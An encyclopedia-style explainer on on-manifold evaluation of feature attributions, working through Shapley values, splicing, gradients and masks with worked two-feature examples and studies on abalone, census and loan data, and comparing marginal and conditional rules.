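# On-manifold evaluation of explanations: testing a model only on inputs like those it was trained on

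## Feature attribution, hidden features and the data manifold

On-manifold evaluation is a way of explaining machine-learning models, and of testing such explanations, by running the models only on inputs that resemble their training data. It belongs to explainable AI, a field that aims to let people examine the decisions of complex models. Researchers usually study a decision by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs look like nothing in the training data, and a network's output on them may reveal little about how it treats real inputs.

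### Scores for the parts of an input

The explanations discussed here are feature attributions, which score each feature of a single input for its contribution to the model's output. A feature is one part of an input, such as a pixel, a column in a table or the colour of a game piece.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The apartment is 50 m², is on the second floor, has a park nearby and bans cats. An attribution divides the €10,000 shortfall among these four features. The park might contribute +€30,000, the area +€10,000, the floor €0 and the cat ban −€50,000, which add up to −€10,000.

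If the model were linear, we could calculate these numbers without a special method. A linear model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a fixed weight $\beta_j$ and adds up the results. The contribution of feature $j$ relative to the average is then $\beta_j x_j - \beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$, and the contributions sum exactly to the gap between this prediction and the average one. A neural network has no such terms. The effect of the cat ban may depend on the floor, the park and the area together, so an investigator has to find it by changing or removing the cat ban and seeing what happens to the price.

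*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of looking for a cause by comparing a case where the suspected factor is present with one where it is absent.

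Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) argue in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* that even methods that delete nothing depend on the question "What if I would change this part of the input?" A gradient, for instance, measures the response to a tiny change in each feature. Methods such as DeepLIFT, which pass scores backwards through the network, compare the signal at every layer with a baseline value.

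### Coalitions and the characteristic function

Several features can be removed at once, so we need notation for which ones remain. We number the features 1 to $n$ and write $N$ for the full set. A coalition $S$ is the set of features that the investigator shows to the model while hiding the rest. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earned together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the earnings.

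A characteristic function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, which is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the apartment case, $v(N)$ is €300,000, and $v(\emptyset)$, the output when no features are known, is the average of €310,000. Many papers on Shapley values call $v$ a "value function", a term with a different meaning in reinforcement learning.

An ordinary network does not come with a $v$. It computes a function of $n$ numbers and cannot produce an output if any of them is missing. Replacing a missing number with zero does not by itself solve the problem, because zero can be a meaningful value, as when a floor number of zero means the ground floor.

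Covert and colleagues start with a model $f$ that maps full inputs to outputs. An explanation by removal also needs a function $F(x,S)$ of an input and a coalition, which should equal $f(x)$ when $S$ contains every feature and should not change when the values of the hidden features change. Many functions $F$ meet both conditions for the same $f$, so the model determines only $v(N)$, and the values of the other coalitions depend on a convention. Covert and colleagues list fourteen conventions from the literature, ranging from replacing hidden features with zeros or grey pixels to using a separate model for each coalition. Two of them, blurring an image and LIME's treatment of tables, fail the second condition because the output still depends on the hidden values.

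A common convention is to fill in the hidden features with values from another data point. To evaluate the coalition of park and area, the textbook chapter draws a second apartment at random and copies its floor (the first) and its cat rule (cats allowed). The model then predicts €320,000. With the cat ban put back, it predicts €310,000, so on this draw the ban contributes −€10,000 to that coalition. Averaging over many draws gives a steadier figure. The filled-in apartment combines features of two real ones, and that combination may be impossible.

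### The Shapley value

The ban's contribution depends on which features the model already has, so a single score requires some average over coalitions. Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings. In the form given by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

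The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, the change in output from revealing $i$ after the features in $S$. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ precede $i$ when all $n$ features are revealed one at a time in random order. There are $n!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them the features in $S$ come first, followed by $i$ and then the rest, since the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

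For the cat ban, there are eight coalitions of the other three features. The empty and full coalitions each get weight 1/4, and the other six get 1/12 each. *Verified SHAP* (2026) writes this weight as $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$, which shows that every coalition size gets the same total weight. Wäldchen and colleagues omit the factor $1/n$ from the formula in their introduction, which would make every score $n$ times too large, but the version they later use for sampling, an average over feature orderings, is correct.

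Shapley values have four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Linearity: for a weighted sum of two characteristic functions, the scores are the same weighted sum of the separate scores.
- Null player: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the argument for games where $v(\emptyset)=0$. One such game has value 1 when a coalition contains every member of some group $T$, and 0 otherwise. The null-player property requires features outside $T$ to get 0, and symmetry and efficiency then require each feature in $T$ to get $1/|T|$. Every characteristic function is a weighted sum of games of this form, so linearity determines the attributions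 for all of them.

But the theorem takes $v$ as given. Two people who fill in hidden features differently will generally get different Shapley values for the same prediction, and both sets will have all four properties.

Sarpong and Commey give an example in which the model multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$, and hidden features are set to 0. Then $v$ is 1 for the full coalition and 0 for the other three. Whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each feature comes second in half the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Yet hiding either feature alone lowers the output by 1. A Shapley value is an average over coalitions, so it need not equal the drop in output from removing one feature.

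### Where the data lie

Now suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data. The calculation above relied on the model's outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but neither input can occur in that data.

Frye and colleagues describe the general situation by supposing that a small number of unobserved causes $z_1,\dots,z_d$ generate the $n$ features, each with a little noise:

$$x_i=g_i(z_1,\dots,z_d;\epsilon_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

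When the noise $\epsilon_i$ is small, a data point still looks like data only if it moves in the $d$ directions that correspond to changes in the causes. The data therefore lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the $n$-dimensional space of possible inputs. Points on it satisfy $n-d$ constraints, $\Psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$, which an arbitrary input will usually break. In the two-feature example, one cause sets both features, so $n=2$ and $d=1$. The single constraint is $x_2-x_1=0$, and the manifold is a diagonal line in the plane.

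Frye and colleagues also give an example from real data, a network that predicts the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight physical measurements. Seven of the eight are tightly correlated weights and lengths, so real abalone fill only a thin part of the eight-dimensional space. An abalone as long as a large one but as light as a tiny one would fall outside it.

In practice, "on-manifold" means "likely under the training distribution", which is a matter of degree. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes off-manifold inputs as combinations of values that could never occur in reality, which covers only the extreme cases. Noise scatters real data around the manifold, and the region they occupy has no natural boundary. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) offers two ways to set one. The first keeps every input whose probability density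 $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The second fixes a share of the probability, $\alpha$, and sets the threshold as high as possible while the region still holds at least that share. One experiment in the paper uses 99.9%. Both methods require choosing a number, and a lower $\epsilon$ or a higher $\alpha$ admits less likely inputs.

The share of possible inputs that lie on the manifold depends on the domain and on the model's training. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a random arrangement of pieces in the board game Connect Four can still be a valid position, provided each side has the right number, whereas random pixels almost never form a valid image. A board with some colours blanked out is off-manifold for a network trained only on complete boards, but on-manifold for one whose training included many such boards.

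### Two forms of the principle

Wäldchen and colleagues' rule is to evaluate the characteristic function, and therefore the model behind it, only on inputs like those the model was trained on.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, apply the idea to scoring explanations. In their opening example, a neural network classified one person as diabetic, and four attribution methods gave four conflicting accounts of why. SHAP scored body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence for diabetes. Choosing between such accounts needs a measure of their quality. Rawal and colleagues require that this measure stay the same when only the model's off-manifold behaviour changes.

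The two-feature example shows why this is useful. On the diagonal, where $x_1=x_2$, the formulas $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ give identical outputs, so one cannot distinguish them with any amount of real data. With hidden features set to 0, however, their Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respectively. The differences come entirely from inputs that never occur. Other models have the same ambiguity. Frye and colleagues note that adding any of the $n-d$ constraints to any of a model's $n$ input slots leaves its output on the data unchanged, since each constraint equals zero there. Every model therefore belongs to an $n(n-d)$-dimensional family of functions that behave identically on the manifold.

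A procedure that uses only the model's outputs on the manifold always passes the test of Rawal and colleagues. A gradient, however, can depend on the model's behavior off the manifold, even when it is computed at a point on it. At $(1,1)$, which is on the manifold, the three formulas have gradients $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which agree only on the slope along the diagonal. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore argue that gradient methods are off-manifold for highly non-linear classifiers, unless the training objective includes the gradient itself.

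Testing a network only on the manifold cannot show which of the three formulas it computes. Taufiq and colleagues object that existing on-manifold methods can assign importance to a feature the model ignores, only because it correlates with one the model uses. Whether this is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model's internal formula or the information the model draws on.

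Wäldchen and colleagues use an agent that learns to play Connect Four by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four of their own wins. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives a probability for each column. Its value function estimates the reward to come, where a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The agent learns through self-play, in which it plays both sides of each game and learns from the results. The features to hide and score are the colours of the pieces already on the board.

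## How inputs outside the training distribution mislead attributions

In the apartment example, hidden features were filled in with values from another data point. This splicing can produce inputs that never occur, and the model's outputs on those inputs are then used to compute the attribution scores for a real input.

### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose the data contain only the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often, and we want to explain the output at $(1,1)$ for three models. Model $f$ returns $x_1$, and model $g$ returns $x_2$. Model $h$ matches $f$ except at $(1,0)$, where it returns 11. All three models output 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, so no test on real data can distinguish them.

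Frye and colleagues write the splicing rule for a model $f$ as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is a random data point and $\bar S$ is the set of hidden features. With nothing shown, the whole input comes from $x'$, and each model outputs 1/2 on average. Showing only $x_1=1$ produces $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. Showing only $x_2=1$ produces $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. With two features there are two orders of revealing them, so

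$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and $\phi_2$ has the same form with the features swapped.

| Model | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $g$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $h$ | 1/2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | −2.5 |

For $h$, averaging 11 and 1 gives $v(\{1\})=6$. Revealing $x_1$ raises the output by 5.5 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 3. Revealing $x_2$ changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the output from 6 to 1 if it comes second, so its attribution is −2.5. The explanation therefore gives the two features large attributions that nearly cancel, even though the model outputs only 0 or 1 on real data.

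The scores for $h$ still add up to 1/2, so checking the efficiency property doesn't reveal the problem. If we replace the 11 with any number $c$, the scores become $(c+1)/4$ and $(1-c)/4$. We can therefore give $x_1$ any score by choosing $c$, without changing any output on the data. With $c=-1$, the scores are 0 and 1/2, the same as for $g$, although $h$ still returns $x_1$ everywhere else.

Different explanations for $f$ and $g$ are defensible because the two models compute different formulas. The scores for $h$ are harder to defend if $h$ is a trained network, because the training data doesn't determine its output at $(1,0)$. A rule that always fills in the hidden feature to match the shown one gives all three models the same scores.

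### Where each family of methods leaves the manifold

SHAP usually relies on splicing, and splices don't follow the data distribution whenever the shown and hidden features depend on each other. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove this. If the shown features come from one file and the hidden features from another, the splices follow the product distribution $p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})$, whereas real files follow the joint distribution $p(x_S,x_{\bar S})$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far distributions differ, equals the mutual information of the shown and hidden features, which is zero only if they are independent. In the two-point data, splicing puts a quarter of the probability on each corner of the square, and the mutual information is one bit.

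The proof shows that the distributions differ, but the difference may be small, and splicing weakly dependent features can produce inputs that all look plausible. Mohseni and colleagues therefore measured the dependence in collections of Windows programs. In two of them, features describing byte frequencies, byte entropy and text strings formed a correlated cluster, probably because packing or compiler behaviour affects them all. For a third, they report interaction information of about 0.20 bits between groups such as headers and imports. This is weaker evidence of dependence, because interaction information measures what two groups reveal about the prediction only in combination, and independent features can have it too. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, and neither alone reveals whether they match, but both together do.

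Frye and colleagues make the departure from the training data visible with spliced images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which scraps of one digit lie over another. Their network classified 98% of real digits correctly, but it made sensible predictions on splices only when the coalition was very large, so that little of the image came from elsewhere. The splicing-based scores therefore came mainly from large coalitions.

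Other ways of filling in hidden features cause similar problems. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) classify constant values, random noise and blurring as out-of-distribution. They count only filling in the missing region with a network trained to do so as in-distribution. They warn that the other replacements may test a model in "undeveloped" regions, where training did not shape its behaviour. Wäldchen and colleagues add that even a method that tries to fill in features realistically works mainly off the manifold if it models their distribution badly, and that this is hard to avoid with real-world data.

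LIME generates many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared these copies with training data using a kernel two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. The copies differed significantly from the training data, and in some cases the linear model matched the original model less well when the difference was larger. The study suggests using real training points near the input instead of altered copies.

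*GLIME* (2023) describes a separate problem with LIME on images. LIME removes whole patches of the picture, so most copies are far from the original. It gives distant copies little weight, but the weighting does not help much when few copies are close. LIME's copies can be far from both the input and the manifold. These are different problems, since another real photograph may be far from the input and still be on the manifold.

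As the three product formulas showed, a gradient can reflect how the model behaves off the manifold, even though gradient methods do not construct altered inputs. Any gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and only the part along the manifold concerns changes that occur in the data.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this split in image classifiers. The tangent space at a point on the manifold consists of the directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. For an explanation $E$ at a point $x$ with tangent space $\mathcal{T}_x$, their measure is

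$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{T}_x}E\rVert_2}{\lVert E\rVert_2},$$

which is 1 if the explanation lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. To know the tangent space exactly, they trained a generative network on MNIST and used its output as a new dataset. The resulting images have 1,024 pixels but lie on a 10-dimensional manifold, so a random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$.

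On these images, the gradients of an ordinary network with over 99% test accuracy scored 0.31 on average. A gradient with that score has only about a tenth of its squared length in the tangent space. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, raised the average to 0.40. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, raised the average for the gradient alone to 0.68. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer the explanation that a model's gradients must lie close to the manifold if the model responds less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

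Accuracy alone does not guarantee that a model's gradients lie along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no errors on a problem while its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold's tangent space for more than 49% of the data. During ordinary training on the digits, the gradient's alignment with the tangent space rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that training by gradient descent often makes gradients informative, but that later changes to the model can undo this.

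Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of attributions for the same digit. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the attribution with more of its length in the tangent space as the more structured one 315 times, and the other 143 times. This is evidence about what people find legible, which may not be what the model uses. They point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. They therefore treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

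Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. The path is usually a straight line. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) argues that this line tends to leave the manifold, because a blend of two images is often unrealistic, and replaces it with a curve through realistic images. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews other alternatives, including a path that gradually blurs the input and one that moves first along features with small partial derivatives.

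Keeping the path on the manifold solves only part of the problem. If the data fill the diagonal, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ never leaves the manifold, but Integrated Gradients still gives scores of 1 and 0 for $f$, and 0 and 1 for $g$. This is because, at each point on the path, it measures how the model responds to changing each feature alone, which moves the input off the diagonal.

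Backward-passing methods, including DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), go off-manifold because of their baselines. Drawing on the original SHAP paper, Wäldchen and colleagues treat the baseline values at each layer as a hypothetical state of the network. Real data may never produce that combination of internal values. This argument is less direct than the one about splicing, and Wäldchen and colleagues do not measure how unusual the baseline states are.

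### Errors in practice

To find out how often splicing gives a wrong explanation, Frye and colleagues built datasets for which they knew the correct one. Each dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features, and each point had a hidden value $z$ of either 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of $z$. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier might therefore have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, and the correct explanation for why it is an outlier is those first five features.

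Frye and colleagues made a dataset at each of several noise levels, with standard deviations $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.15, and trained an isolation forest on each. An isolation forest detects outliers by how easily random splits separate them from other points. Every forest classified the data with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest scores. With splicing, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at $\sigma=0.01$ and two thirds at $\sigma=0.15$. The error rate was far lower when the hidden features came from their true distribution given the shown ones.

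The errors arise because splicing itself creates outliers. Suppose a coalition contains features 6 to 12 of an outlier, all near 1. The other 13 features come from a random data point, which has $z=0$ about half the time. When it does, the splice has seven features near 1 and thirteen near 0, a pattern absent from the data. The forest's outputs on such splices were often high, so $v(S)$ could be high before the coalition included any of the five faulty features. In one case, feature 7 scored higher than features 2, 4 and 5.

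The known answer describes how the data arose, so the forest might still rely on feature 7. But the high outputs that gave feature 7 its score came largely from inputs unlike the forest's training data, so they are poor evidence about how the forest detected the real outlier.

Splicing can also distort summaries over a whole dataset. A feature's global Shapley value is its average contribution, over the data, to the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The global values add up to the model's average probability for the correct label, minus the average with randomly shuffled labels. Frye and colleagues therefore interpret each value as the part of the model's accuracy that the feature accounts for, so a negative value would mean that the feature makes the model worse.

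A network trained to predict whether an abalone was older than the median age was right 78% of the time on test data. When hidden measurements were replaced with values spliced in from other abalone, one of the eight measurements got a large negative global attribution. Such splices can easily combine weights and lengths that no real animal has. When the hidden measurements were instead drawn from an estimate of their distribution given the shown ones, all the global attributions were positive.

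A smaller example with two binary features makes the cause easier to see. Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of the features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome as death. Severe cases usually receive intensive treatment, so treatment is correlated with death in the data, although at a given severity more treatment slightly lowers the risk. Splicing gives too much weight to rare cases, such as a mildly ill patient who receives intensive treatment and dies. Treatment then gets a negative global value, as if knowing about it made the predictions less accurate.

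In another experiment, splicing concealed a network's dependence on sex. Frye and colleagues trained a network on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared it with a modified version whose output hardly changed when only the entry for sex changed. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had the same test accuracy. With splicing, the global value for sex fell to zero in the modified network, while on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

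The census networks resemble $f$ and $g$ in the two-feature example. Other entries in a person's record carry information about sex, and a model can use them in place of the sex entry. A zero is a fair description of how the modified network responds to the sex entry alone. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the network's decisions no longer varied with sex, since almost all of them had stayed the same. Wäldchen and colleagues report that researchers have built models that exploit this gap to hide biases. Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a score for explanations that is meant to help expose such biases.

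### Masks that add evidence

Off-manifold inputs can also distort the results of tests researchers use to rank explanation methods. A common test for images keeps the pixels an explanation ranks highest, replaces the rest with noise and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If the output stays the same, the explanation is assumed to have found the important pixels.

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, use almost the same quantity to produce explanations. They search for a mask $s$, which gives every input value a number between 0 and 1, that minimises

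$$D(s)=\mathbb{E}_{n}\Bigl[\bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(s\odot x+(1-s)\odot n)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le k.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the classifier's score for the class it predicted, $n$ is Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $k$ limits how much of the image the mask can keep. On 50 photographs of animals and vehicles, these masks preserved the classifier's output much better than LIME, SHAP and several other methods, especially when few pixels remained.

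Wäldchen and colleagues found a second bird's head, absent from the original, in masks for a photograph of a bird. Four versions of the optimiser produced one, whereas a simple sensitivity map did not. The optimiser can select dark pixels in the shape of a head, and the outline becomes visible to the classifier because the surrounding noise does not depend on which pixels the mask keeps. If the replacement pixels followed the distribution of real images given the visible ones, more black would probably surround the black pixels and the head would disappear. Wäldchen and colleagues call such a mask a "superstimulus", an artificial signal that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. A mask can therefore score well on a removal-based test by adding evidence that the image did not contain.

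Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on 500 photographs in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Their hallucination score is the number of edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edges in the original. Masks that could select pixels freely had extremely high scores, and one of them created an artificial barn. Masks that had to be smooth created almost no new edges. Yet the unrestricted masks did best on one of the paper's quality measures, which divides the share of the class probability that a mask preserves by the share of the image's information that it keeps.

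Kolek and colleagues nevertheless fill the hidden parts with noise rather than realistic content. They argue that a network that fills in missing regions might restore exactly what the classifier needs, so a mask could delete an important part of the image without penalty. Macdonald and colleagues also prefer plain noise, because replacements adapted to the data can make it harder to uncover the classifier's reasoning. Kolek and colleagues instead restrict what a mask can draw by applying it to shearlets, building blocks that represent edges at different scales and angles. They prove that such a mask cannot create new edges on idealised continuous images. This prevents invented barns and birds' heads, but the classifier still has to classify images filled with noise, which are unlike anything in its training data.

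## Choosing what a hidden feature should mean

Frye and colleagues recommend filling in the hidden features with values that fit the shown ones, to avoid unrealistic inputs. This also changes which features get credit, and some researchers think it credits the wrong ones.

### Three rules

The disputed rules all average the model's output over possible values of the hidden features, but differ in where those values come from. Here $X$ is a random data point.

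The marginal rule is the splicing of the previous section, which ignores the shown values when it draws the hidden ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional rule averages only over data points that share the shown values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, the restricted rule. It makes splices as the marginal rule does, but discards every splice outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ and averages over the rest:

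$$v_{\mathcal Z}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

The region is an estimate of the data manifold, for example the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data.

We can try all three rules on the models from the previous section, $f=x_1$, $g=x_2$ and $h$, which agree on the only two data points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$, the marginal rule gave them scores of $(\tfrac12,0)$, $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,-2.5)$.

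Under the conditional rule, $x_1=1$ implies $x_2=1$, so $v(\{1\})=1$ for all three models. Likewise, $v(\{2\})=1$, while $v(\emptyset)$ is still 1/2. Whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1/2, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/4, and $f$, $g$ and $h$ have the same explanation.

The restricted rule also gives 1/4 and 1/4. Its region contains only the two data points, so the rule keeps a splice with $x_1=1$ only if $x_2$ is also 1. The compromise therefore disappears when the features determine each other completely.

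It reappears when the dependence is looser. In an example from Taufiq and colleagues, $x_2$ equals $x_1$ with probability $p$. For $f$ at $(1,1)$, the conditional rule then gives $x_2$ a score of $\tfrac12(p-\tfrac12)$. When $p=0.9$, $x_2$ scores 0.2 and $x_1$ scores 0.3. All four corners of the square now occur in the data, and a 99.9% region includes them all, so the restricted rule discards nothing and returns the marginal scores of 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Once $p$ exceeds 0.999, the same region excludes the two mismatched corners and the restricted scores jump to 1/4 each, although the data and the conditional scores hardly change at that point.

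### Should an unused feature get credit?

The output of model $f$ does not depend on $x_2$, yet the conditional rule gives $x_2$ half of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to such attributions. They propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, whatever the values of the other features. The marginal rule always satisfies this axiom. If feature $i$ never affects the output, taking its value from $x$ gives the same output as taking it from another data point, so revealing $i$ never changes $v$.

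The null-player property in Shapley's theorem is similar to Dummy, but it applies to $v$, not the model. Revealing $x_2$ first changes the conditional $v$ for $f$ from 1/2 to 1, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. Conditional scores can therefore have all four of Shapley's properties and still violate Dummy. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which fills in hidden features from a single reference input and has its own uniqueness theorem.

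Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum add a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). As Taufiq and colleagues present it, $v(S)$ should capture the effect of setting the shown features to their values, written $do(X_S=x_S)$ in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. Conditioning does not measure this effect, because observing one feature also changes what we should expect of the others.

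Janzing and colleagues separate the real-world features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A person's age may affect their income, but typing a different age into a form leaves the income typed beside it unchanged. The hidden inputs therefore keep their usual distribution:

$$p(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=p(X_{\bar S}).$$

Averaging over this distribution is the marginal rule, which is why many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional".

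In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared the two rules on a linear model trained on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. The marginal rule gave body-mass index a score of zero. The conditional rule gave it substantial credit when the researchers included it among the features to score, and the other features then got less. Under the conditional rule, the scores of the features a model uses can therefore depend on which unused features an analyst includes.

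### Should models that behave alike get the same explanation?

Frye and colleagues reply that a model's formula can be a poor guide to what its decisions depend on. Suppose $x_1$ records a person's sex, and the other features determine it through some function $x_1=\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n)$. Anyone can then rewrite a model $f$ as

$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f\bigl(\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),x_2,\dots,x_n\bigr).$$

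The new model has no input for sex, so the marginal rule gives sex a score of zero. But the model returns the same output as $f$ for every real person, so any bias between men and women is unchanged. The conditional rule gives both models the same scores because it evaluates them only on inputs where they agree. The modified census network in the previous section is an approximate example.

On this view, the credit given to body-mass index may be useful. Chen and colleagues note that a conditional score can reveal a model's reliance on a sensitive feature through its correlates, even when the developers left that feature out of the model. They add that other checks, such as correlation analysis, can also find such correlates.

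Conditional scores also have a clear meaning when a model is accurate. If $f$ returns the true probability of a label $y$ for every full input, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=p(y\mid x_S),$$

which is the best possible prediction from the shown features alone. Frye and colleagues tested this with survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the original forest's global conditional scores.

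None of the retrained forests had to process a made-up value, so they are a good check on the conditional rule. They support reading the rule's scores as a measure of how much each answer reveals about LSD use. But they provide little evidence about how the original forest combines the answers, which is what supporters of the marginal rule want to know.

The disagreement is easy to see in linear models. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Yet the marginal score for such a model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean. This is the contribution we read off the weights in the introduction.

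Chen and colleagues use the model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, and $x_1$ is independent of both. Observing $x_2=1$ then raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, and the conditional scores work out at

$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

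At perfect correlation, $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 2.5 each. The marginal scores are suited to recovering the model's weights, while the conditional scores are suited to measuring the information in each feature.

Chen and colleagues point out that the original SHAP paper defines $v$ by the conditional rule but in practice approximates it with the marginal rule.

### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model, which calls for the marginal rule, or true to the data, which calls for the conditional rule.

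Chen and colleagues' example for the marginal rule is a bank that rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know why this model rejected it and what would change the decision. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. These fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

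This result follows almost directly from the form of the model. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so the marginal score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ is set to its average. No other ranking could do better on this test. The experiment shows that marginal scores are good for predicting the effect of editing a model's inputs one at a time. Real applicants may not be able to change one input alone, since a change in one part of their finances often changes others.

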